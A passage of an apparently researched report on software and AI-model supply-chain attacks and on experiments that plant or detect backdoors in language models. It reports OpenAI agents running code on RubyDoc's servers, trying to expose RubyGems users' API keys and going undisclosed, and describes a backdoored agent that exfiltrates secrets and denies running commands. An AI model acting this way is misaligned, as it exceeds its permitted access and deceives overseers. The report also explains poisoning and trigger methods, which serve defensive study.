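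Jia Tan also had support from accounts that appeared to belong to other people, but still spent more than two years earning the volunteer's trust. A model can work without a break, and one operator can run many copies, so an attacker could approach hundreds of small projects at once with little effort. Even if most maintainers refused, any project that accepted the change would build and sign the backdoor through its own pipeline, and users' signature checks would pass. Requiring a second person to review every change helps only if maintainers know that the author's and reviewer's accounts don't belong to the same person.

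### The RubyGems packages

RubyGems, the main registry for Ruby packages as PyPI is for Python, received a large number of strange packages on 11 and 12 May 2026. It stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 packages. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* noted at the time that the target seemed to be the registry, not its users.

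The packages puzzled the security companies that examined them, because they fetched documents anyone could already read, such as meeting calendars from the websites of London councils. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that a group of OpenAI's internal agents had written the packages, apparently while looking up information on the web.

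The method depended on RubyDoc.info, a separate site that automatically builds documentation for each new Ruby package and can run a script from inside the package as it does so. The agents published packages whose scripts used RubyDoc's servers to fetch the documents from other websites. Heaton (2026) reports in *AI agents attacked RubyGems, and nobody noticed for months* that Aaron Patterson, a core contributor to Ruby, examined the code and confirmed that this worked. Publishing a package was enough to run its code, so nobody had to install it.

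The first evidence for OpenAI's involvement was circumstantial. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed it as their author. Anyone could have added these labels, as with the marker in the xinference malware. An AI-text detector classified sample packages as entirely AI-written, but that doesn't show whose model wrote them.

The overlap with another incident is stronger evidence of a link to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki to exchange answers during a web-search task. A later batch of RubyGems packages, from June, requested 49 of the same files as those agents. The May packages requested different files but used the same retrieval methods, and 1,397 packages mentioned a page-fetching service that the wiki agents had relied on heavily (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained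 RCE on RubyDoc Servers*, 2026). Willison also found this overlap the most convincing part of the evidence (*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, 2026).

OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved and described their work as benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). That description does not really conflict with the researchers' account. Collecting public council documents is harmless, but the agents ran code on someone else's servers to do it. Willison points out that one of them left a comment in its package calling it a "malicious crawler".

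The number of packages that came from OpenAI is uncertain. Kitts and colleagues attribute more than 2,000 from those two days to the agents. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, by the security company Mend, describes tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts. If Mend's figure is right, either the agents published far more than the researchers identified or someone else was flooding the registry at the same time. RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote the packages.

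It is also unclear whether the agents obtained anyone's keys. Some packages tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems that could reveal other users' API keys, and the registry did not fix it until July. Kitts and colleagues could study only the published packages, not the agents' reasoning or the results of their attempts. Key theft is the part of the incident that matters most for updates, because a user's key can carry permission to publish. A thief could use it to send a malicious new version of an established package to everyone who already relied on it, whereas the junk packages were new and hardly anyone had a reason to install them.

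According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its role before the report appeared. Willison thinks that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it found the attack and said nothing. The public evidence does not show which is true.

### How the attacks came to light

The table compares the cases that reached users or a public registry. It assumes that the user checks for a signature from the expected publisher, whether or not the project offered one at the time.

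| Incident | Step compromised | Would a signature check have passed? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build machine | Yes | FireEye, after a break-in to its own network |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Unregistered dependency name | No | Unclear; the uploader claims to have reported it |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Maintainer's role | Yes | An engineer outside the project |
| Ultralytics, first two versions, 2024 | Release pipeline | Yes | A user who compared the package with the code |
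| Ultralytics, last two versions, 2024 | Old upload token | No | Project and users were already on alert |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Source repository | Yes | Outside security researchers |
| False Postmark tool, 2025 | None: the attacker was the publisher | Yes, for the tool's own publisher; no, for Postmark | Outside security researchers |
| mlflow-ui, 2026 | Unregistered package name | No genuine publisher to check for | PyPI's systems or a person in Vienna |
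| RubyGems, 2026 | Documentation server and registry accounts | Yes, for each package's own publisher | Registry staff and security companies; outside researchers later made the link to OpenAI |

People outside the supplier noticed most of these attacks, in several cases because they could compare the release with public code or examine it on their own machines. Customers of a closed model have no public code to compare it with and cannot inspect the model file.

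These are also only the attacks that someone discovered, so we can't tell from them how common each kind is. Suppose attackers send out 50 noisy malicious updates and 50 quiet ones, and defenders discover 90% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. The public record then contains 45 noisy attacks and 5 quiet ones, which makes 90% of attacks look noisy when only half are.

Known cases are probably biased toward malicious updates with noticeable side effects. Such effects exposed both the XZ Utils backdoor and the March LiteLLM malware, and versions without them might have stayed in use for much longer. The recorded times to detection are biased too, because they exclude updates that nobody has caught. The agents' attacks are unusual because the agents' developers kept transcripts that they could search afterwards. Human attackers rarely leave their victims comparable records.

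There appears to be no public case of an attacker delivering backdoored weights as an update to a deployed model. The malicious AI packages carried their attacks in ordinary code, as did the harmful models that researchers found on Hugging Face in 2024. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which supplies weights to many operators, and reached its production systems. That access does not by itself mean they altered any model.

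The closest known case changed a deployed model's instructions but not its weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. Users noticed within hours because the claims appeared in replies about unrelated subjects. They would not have noticed a backdoor that stayed inactive until it met a rare trigger.

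The lack of a public case may mean that attackers have not bothered. Stolen passwords and keys are useful at once, and ordinary malware is an easy way to get them. A backdoor in weights takes more skill and is useful only if someone later uses the model in the right setting. It is also possible that such backdoors exist and nobody has found them.

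## Experiments that hide backdoors in model updates

Researchers have built many backdoored models to learn what an attacker could hide in the weights. Later experiments followed the approach of *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained image classifiers on data that included altered pictures with false labels. The classifiers were as accurate as usual on ordinary pictures, so a customer who measured only accuracy would have accepted them. But a small mark, such as a sticker on a stop sign, made them give the attacker's answer.

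In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues did the same with language models to test whether safety training would remove the backdoor. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt stated one year and code with exploitable flaws when it stated the next. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan*, by Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), such behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. Suppliers often use the same kinds of training to patch a model, so a patched version may still contain the previous version's backdoor.

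### When safety training seems to work

Later results are more mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that ended in a certain phrase. When they poisoned 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse, it complied with more than 90% of harmful requests ending in that phrase. When they then trained the models on clean *preference data* (pairs of answers in which one is marked as better), compliance fell to almost zero at every model size.

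The attackers' differing control over training may explain part of the difference. In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers controlled all of the training that planted the backdoor, while Sanderson and colleagues assumed an attacker who could alter only a small part of someone else's data. Anyone who controls an update file is in the stronger position, like the *Sleeper Agents* researchers.

Clean training also had not fully erased the backdoor. On the smallest model, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and then 1% of the preference pairs. The model complied with nearly all triggered requests. When they poisoned only the preference data, they needed to poison 2% of the pairs to reach 100% compliance. In a second version of the experiment, a separate model learned from the preference data to score answers. Poisoning 5% of that data had no meaningful effect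 alone, but it restored a backdoor from the earlier stage. A supplier who checks each round of training separately could therefore conclude that neither round is dangerous.

### The 250-document result

An attacker may not need access to the supplier, because suppliers train models on text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of malicious documents in that text, not their share of it. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would be impractical for large models.

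They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more clean text, as developers normally do. Each model also saw 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 documents the attack failed, and with 250 it worked at every size. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

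$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply about 600 times as much text.

Gibberish is easy to teach, however, because the model doesn't have to choose an action or understand the situation. Souly and colleagues picked it partly because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the gibberish result does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

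The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to how suppliers make patches. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so a dishonest contractor might be able to poison a genuine patch.

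### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without changing the model again.

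One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's employees would supply themselves during ordinary work.

With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger, and on 10.5% with the rare characters. Counting one success in 32 is lenient. If $p$ is the chance on each try, and it is the same for every prompt, then

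$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 8\%$$

An attacker may need only one success, though, and a busy agent could encounter the trigger many times a day. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Poisoned documents that stated the rule as if it were a fact gave the 92.7% figure, while poisoned sample conversations that showed an agent following the rule gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily replaces a habit of replying in a certain way but does not correct a false belief.

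These attacks used far more than 250 poisoned documents. At 0.1%, the training text contained about 500,000 of them. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-character trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 short documents totaled about 500,000 tokens, which produced only a very weak command-running backdoor, although a similar amount (420,000 tokens) had reliably taught models to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger at these lower doses.

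### Safe to load, unsafe to run

Unlike these learned backdoors, the harmful Hugging Face models of 2024 carried code that ran when the model was loaded. Many model files use *pickle*, Python's usual format for saving objects. A pickle file holds instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object when it opens the file, so an attacker can add an instruction that starts a program.

A newer format called *safetensors* prevents this attack by storing weights purely as numbers, with no instructions to run. Scanners that look for suspicious instructions in pickle files also help. But a backdoor in the weights consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model, so safetensors preserves it too. The harm comes later, when a person or program acts on the model's output.

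Haryati and Zychlinski, of the security company JFrog, hid a backdoor in an adapter for Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. Training the adapter took about three hours on one Apple computer. The adapted model checks for evidence that it can run commands, such as a list of tools in its instructions. If it finds any, it starts the conversation by reading a secret from the machine it controls and sends the secret out inside requests to look up website addresses. It then answers the user normally.

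The attacker never has to send a trigger, because the victim supplies it by using the model as an agent. Someone who evaluates the model as a chatbot sees nothing wrong.

Haryati and Zychlinski tested the model in 45 combinations of tool format and machine set-up. It behaved as they intended in all of them, including issuing no command when it had no tools. It still ran the command in all 20 trials where it was instructed not to run anything at the start, and it never disclosed the command when asked what it had run. The original Qwen model did none of this in 24 comparison runs. The backdoored model still leaked the secret in five of six tool formats behind a firewall that blocked everything except address lookups, but not when the lookup server answered only for approved addresses.

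The model issued the same command every time, and the attack failed silently on machines that lacked the one program it used. The experiment covered only one model and one planted secret, but it shows that the attack is cheap. Haryati and Zychlinski also cite a demonstration in which the company ProjectDiscovery trained a similar backdoor for less than $50.

### Harm split between two files

Some attacks depend on neither the weights nor the file format. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* leaves the model untouched and alters two files around it. These are the *wrapper*, which is code that prepares the model's input and formats its answer, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains values that confirm the marker and the wrapper's text. The wrapper changes the model's answer only when both checks succeed.

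Splitting the trigger across files leaves less for a reviewer to notice in each one. The trigger was easy to see in simpler versions that kept it all in one file. The researchers added harmless text, such as a banner, to the answers of fifteen models. On the five models in the main comparison, the change took effect in 91% to 100% of cases, and in 68% to 82% after the researchers applied various scanners, filters and partial signing.

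Testing fifteen models adds only limited evidence, because the wrapper acts after the model has answered and does much the same thing with each one. The check also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper. A dishonest supplier or employee could put it there, but an outsider who controlled only the two files could not. The wrapper is also ordinary code, so a reviewer who reads both files together has a fair chance of understanding it.

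### Adapters that turn malicious after compression

Adapters attract attackers because they are small and people share them freely. LoRA, the most common type, leaves the base model's weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

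*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably put backdoors in adapters. According to the paper, public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often install them after only a quick check. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) considers an attacker who advertises a malicious adapter as an upgrade to the model's reasoning. The same disguise would work just as well for a malicious update.

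Testing an adapter before using it may not reveal a backdoor, because operators often test a model at full precision and then compress it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) exploited this gap in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. Compression rounds the base model's weights, so $W$ becomes a slightly different matrix $Q(W)$. They trained adapters so that the model gives the right answer with $W + BA$ and the attacker's answer with $Q(W) + BA$. The attacker needs only the public base model and does not have to know which compression method the victim will use.

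One of the adapters screened requests for unsafe content. At full precision, it wrongly approved 7.33% of requests on the attacker's chosen topic, the same rate as an adapter without the backdoor. After a common form of 4-bit compression, it approved 70.67%, while the clean adapter approved 7.67%. Across three tasks, three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and five compression methods, the attack worked on between 47.67% and 100% of the targeted inputs. With one compression method, an adapter that selected which function to call also chose the attacker's function on 14% of unrelated requests.

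This backdoor applies to a whole topic and needs no secret phrase, so an operator who tested the compressed model on ordinary unsafe requests would very likely have noticed it. The attack works against people who test one version and run another, which is much easier to correct than the general problem of rare triggers.

An attacker who controls the full weights can prepare for several kinds of change at once. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave well as released but badly after compression, *pruning* (removing less important weights) or merging with another model. During training, they imitated these changes by disturbing the weights in simple, random ways. The attack worked at most 6% of the time before any change. Afterwards, it worked at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 tests, on four models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters.

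The 20% threshold is low, and the results varied with details that the attacker cannot control. In one case, the same compression method gave a success rate of 16% or 95% depending on the sample text used to adjust it. Some of the altered models also became worse at ordinary tasks. Two of the three backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B kept only about 91% of the original's benchmark scores on average, and a buyer who compared them with the original might well notice the loss. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) also reports some loss of quality, and only a weak effect in one of its models.

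Compression can also destroy a backdoor that was not designed to survive it, but *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found compression to be an unreliable defence. In that experiment, AI agents edited backdoors directly into the weights of models that read images and text. A content-moderation model edited by Claude Opus 5.5 kept its backdoor in full at both levels of compression tested. Several other models lost the backdoor but also stopped working properly.

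### Fine-tuning that activates a backdoor

A genuine safety update can activate a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the attacker simulates a user's later fine-tuning while preparing the model. The released model behaves normally until the user fine-tunes it, and then the harmful behaviour emerges, even if the attacker knew nothing about the user's data. In the experiments, this behaviour included inserting advertisements and complying with harmful requests. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that process images, in which the attacker plants a backdoor and then suppresses it until someone fine-tunes the whole model.

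Suppose an organisation downloads such a model, which appears safe, and later patches it with its own clean examples. The patched model is dangerous, even though nobody has tampered with the patch and its signature and training record are accurate. An investigator who looked only at what had changed would find nothing malicious.

However, the backdoor becomes much weaker if the fine-tuning teaches something that conflicts with it, so a patch that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests might remove a backdoor that makes it comply. A patch on an unrelated subject would offer less protection. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an example, a backdoor that lets a base model's maker extract the data that others later use to fine-tune the model. More fine-tuning did not weaken this backdoor, and the extracted data matched the originals more closely as training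 went on. The researchers attribute this to the secret instruction being very different from anything in the new data.

### What control of an update provides

Someone who can replace the final model file can train the model privately, test it, and discard versions that fail, so they don't need to poison data and hope that the effect survives. Someone who controls only an adapter has less freedom, but that was enough for two of the attacks above.

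| Attack | What the attacker must control | Would a hijacked update provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* and *Sleeper Agents* | Training | Yes, because the attacker can train elsewhere and replace the file |
| Poisoned web text (Souly and colleagues; Hu and colleagues) | Some documents in the training data | Not needed: the supplier's own next model could absorb them |
| Poisoned fine-tuning and preference data (Sanderson and colleagues) | Some examples in one or both stages | Not needed: a genuine update could include them |
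| Data theft by an agent (Haryati and Zychlinski) | An adapter or the full weights | Yes |
| *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* | Wrapper, settings file and a key on the victim's machine | The files, but not necessarily the key |
| Adapter activated by compression (Li and colleagues) | The adapter | Yes, if the operator compresses the base model |
| Model activated by compression, pruning or merging (Zhan and colleagues) | The full weights | Yes, if the operator then changes the model |
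| Backdoor activated by fine-tuning | The full weights of an earlier version | Yes, and a later genuine update may activate it |

Operators who run an open model themselves are exposed to the attacks in every row of the table. Customers who use a closed model over the internet can't install a bad adapter or compress the model, but they depend on the supplier to keep the training data and the final file safe.

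### How closely laboratory models resemble deployed ones

Whether these models are realistic depends on what an organisation runs. People download Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and use them for work such as filtering content or calling other programs, so the model in an experiment can be the same one an organisation has deployed.

No experiment described here planted a backdoor in a leading commercial model. Those models are far larger than those tested, and their suppliers train them in more stages. Hu and colleagues found that success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as their models grew from 0.6 to 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and they expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. *Sleeper Agents* also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. But Hu and colleagues tested only three sizes, which is too few to predict the behaviour of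 a model hundreds of times bigger. They also did not test the effect of the extra training on high-quality text that many suppliers now add after the main stage.

The behaviours in these experiments are simpler than those a real attacker might want. Hu and colleagues' agents and JFrog's agent each repeated a fixed command. A backdoored coding assistant that wrote a different, subtle flaw into each program would be harder to spot. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant such a behaviour as durably as a fixed command.

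## Experiments that try to detect a bad update

A detection rate means little without the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless updates that a scanner wrongly flags, because a scanner that flags every update will catch every malicious one. Researchers know both rates best for ordinary code, where they can collect thousands of real attacks. For model weights, they mostly have to rely on backdoors that researchers planted.

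### Scanning packages

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 scanners on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. IntelGuard, which uses a language model, had the highest F1 score, at 96%. This score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were real. GuardDog, which follows sensitive data through the code, came second at 93% and was the best of the conventional tools. The other scanners caught between 44% and 99% of the malware, and between 50% and nearly 100% of their alarms were real.

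Scanners have trouble telling malicious packages from harmless ones because both use the same functions. The same call can start a build script or give an attacker control of the machine. In addition, about 21% of the malware was in places that code-analysis tools don't examine, such as a package's settings file.

Scanners that learn from past malware can go out of date quickly. One scanner's score fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023. Guo and colleagues found that attackers had started writing shorter, simpler code that looked more like an ordinary package, rather than becoming more sophisticated.

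The test may have favoured GuardDog, because the experts who confirmed which packages were malicious looked mainly at the lines that GuardDog and one other scanner had flagged. The test was also fairly easy, since 80% of the malware made no attempt to evade detection. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) rewrote malicious Python packages without changing what the code did, and the new versions got past several leading scanners 87% of the time. Training their own scanner on rewritten examples made it 2.5 times more robust. Over 80 days of real PyPI uploads, the retrained scanner found six more disguised packages than the earlier version but missed two undisguised ones that the earlier version had caught.

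### Why most alarms can be false

Almost half the packages in Guo and colleagues' test were malicious. Malicious updates are much rarer in real use, so most alarms can be false even when the scanner is good.

Suppose 1 update in 10,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million updates, 100 are malicious and the scanner catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is

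$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

or about 1 in 106. A scanner that caught every malicious update would barely improve this, to 1 in 101. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would improve it to about 1 in 12.

Requiring two scanners to agree can help even more. If both are as good as the one above and make their mistakes independently, nearly half the remaining alarms are real, although the pair catches only 90% of the attacks. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the same unusual but harmless code can trigger false alarms in both. Guo and colleagues found that some combinations outperformed every scanner used alone, but that adding a scanner with many false alarms could make a good scanner's results worse.

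PyPI has had this problem. It began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to Montaruli and colleagues. They therefore set their own scanner to a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. On an average day it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms, so slightly more than half its alarms were real. This result is better than in the example partly because at least 1 package in 1,000 was malicious. Nobody knows how many malicious packages the scanner missed.

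A company checks far fewer packages than PyPI does, so it can accept a higher false-alarm rate. Montaruli and colleagues allowed a rate of 10% for a multinational that used 1,596 packages, and its security team had to review only 1.24 false alarms a day.

### Checking the source and running the package

A checker can also compare a published package with its public source code. This comparison exposed the first malicious Ultralytics release and would have exposed all three malicious LiteLLM versions, but there is little evidence of how often it works. Guo and colleagues list a tool, LastJSMile, that looks for package files that are missing from the source, but it isn't publicly available.

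Solarin and colleagues' rebuilds showed that many mismatches have innocent causes, so an automatic alarm based on exact comparison would go off far too often. But a mismatch also shows a reviewer where to look, and would have pointed to the odd line in LiteLLM 1.107.0's build settings.

Testers can also run the package on an isolated machine, called a *sandbox*, and watch what it does. This can reveal behaviour that is hard to recognise in the code, but some malware checks whether it is on a test machine and does nothing if it is. The scanners in Guo and colleagues' study caught such packages only 52% of the time on average. Malware can also wait before acting, as the SolarWinds backdoor did.

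The sandbox must not hold real credentials, or it can be compromised, as happened to the security company's scanner that ran Claude Mythos 5's package.

### Review by AI models

Language models can read code and judge its purpose, but their results depend heavily on what other information they are given. Guo and colleagues compared two tools that used the same model to review packages. SocketAI used only the package's contents, while IntelGuard also looked up similar cases in a collection built from more than 8,000 reports on earlier attacks. IntelGuard caught 49 percentage points more of the malware, though part of the gap may be because Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description.

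An attacker can also add text to a package to influence an AI reviewer, such as a comment that presents the malicious code as a routine test. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. An AI reviewer is useful alongside a sandbox or a source comparison, which the same text can't mislead.

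### Unsafe patches without an attacker

AI models now write many patches, and a patch can introduce a new vulnerability even when no one intends it to. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) studied this with SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in Python projects and the developers' fixes for them. They had Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, write a patch for each of about 21,000 problems, given the report and the files the developers had changed.

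The researchers looked for new vulnerabilities in three stages:

1. They ran three code scanners on every changed file, before and after the patch, and kept only the warnings that were new.
2. They dropped a warning unless at least two of the three scanners had found a new problem in the same file.
3. One of them inspected each remaining case by hand to judge whether it was a plausible threat.

| | New warnings | Two scanners agreed | Confirmed by hand |
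|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,440 | 185 | 135 |
| Developers | 1,398 | 17 | 12 |

Llama's patches introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' patches for the same problems. The scanners had raised almost as many warnings about the developers' patches as about Llama's, so counting only warnings would have shown hardly any difference. The true totals are probably higher, because the second stage also removes real flaws that only one scanner can detect.

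In one case, Llama was asked to strengthen a project's password protection but replaced it with a weaker method. Ordinary tests would probably not catch this, since users could still log in.

Still, only about 0.6% of Llama's patches contained a confirmed vulnerability. The developers' patches had also been through their projects' usual process before being merged, while nobody had reviewed Llama's. Some of the difference may be due to review rather than the developers' greater skill.

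Sajadi and colleagues tested newer systems on a subset of 2,294 problems. GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, introduced three vulnerabilities, compared with nine for Llama and two for the developers. Three of the four AI agents introduced two to four each. The fourth, OpenHands, introduced 44, but 35 were in three problems where it rewrote large parts of the software. None of these systems is close to the best available in late 2026, so the study is better evidence that AI patches need security checks than of how often current models introduce vulnerabilities.

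### Scanning model files

Scanners for model files look mainly for instructions that would run a program when someone loads the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compares several scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. PickleScan, which checks files against a list of dangerous functions, missed 5 malicious files and wrongly flagged 16 (6%) of the harmless ones. Some of the malicious files used functions not on its list. Two other tools wrongly rejected 51 and 91 of the harmless files.

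The paper's own tool, ModelShield, runs the model and watches what it does. It raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the 84 malicious files, or 56%. At least two of the missed files tried to use a program that wasn't included with the model, so there was no attack to observe. Even with no false alarms in 252 files, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the $3/n$ rule for clean tests, which would be slightly worse than the scanner in the example above.

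Sites that share models display scan results next to each file, and these results can be misleading. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious test files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" because none of its scanners could read their format, Skops. "Not scanned" would have been more accurate. Hugging Face also labelled some harmless models "Unsafe" because they contained custom code.

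A correct warning helps only if someone acts on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged and found 22% of them in the code of at least one open-source project. None of the common ways that code used the models included checking where the model came from. Some of the flags may have been false alarms, which could be one reason developers ignored them.

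### Reconstructing a trigger

None of these file scanners can detect a backdoor that the model has learned. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, funded the TrojAI programme to find such backdoors. Research teams built detectors, and testers from several laboratories and NIST, the US standards agency, tried them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

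*Weight analysis* looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests.

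Trigger inversion can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model may have learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and an attacker could exploit this much as they would a backdoor. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model, although an operator may have good reason to reject the update either way.

For large language models, Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs to search. A Microsoft team published a way to narrow the search less than two weeks later. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works as follows:

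1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The model often recites its training examples, sometimes with the trigger included.
2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It checks whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's answers.

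In the third step, each candidate $x$ gets a score averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low score is suspicious. The first term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the answer becomes unusually predictable, and the third is low when the answer is very different from the model's normal one. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms.

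The candidate can activate the backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that answered with a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In the cases it missed, either the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text or it did not reach the top ten. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as

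$$1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 21\%$$

The scanner can find candidates without information about the backdoor's purpose, but its last step has to measure a particular kind of harm. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that steals data would require a third. Microsoft (2026) also says that the scanner requires the model's weights, works best on fixed responses, and should be only one part of a wider defence.

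The scanner also depends on memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of memorised training examples in its own backdoored model.

### Probing internal activity

A *probe* is a simple formula that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built probes for the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?", first with the answer "no" and then with "yes", and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay in that direction.

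The probe gave a randomly chosen prompt that would activate the backdoor a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time, although the researchers built it without any information about the trigger. The probe's scores showed no such separation on a version of the model without a backdoor.

The researchers were surprised and suspected that the backdoor was unusually easy to see. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The researchers suggest that their method of planting the backdoor may have produced the strong signal, so a backdoor made differently might not show up as clearly.

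*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly accurate detection in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. But the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, likewise describes probes as useful for audits but unable to show what causes a behaviour.

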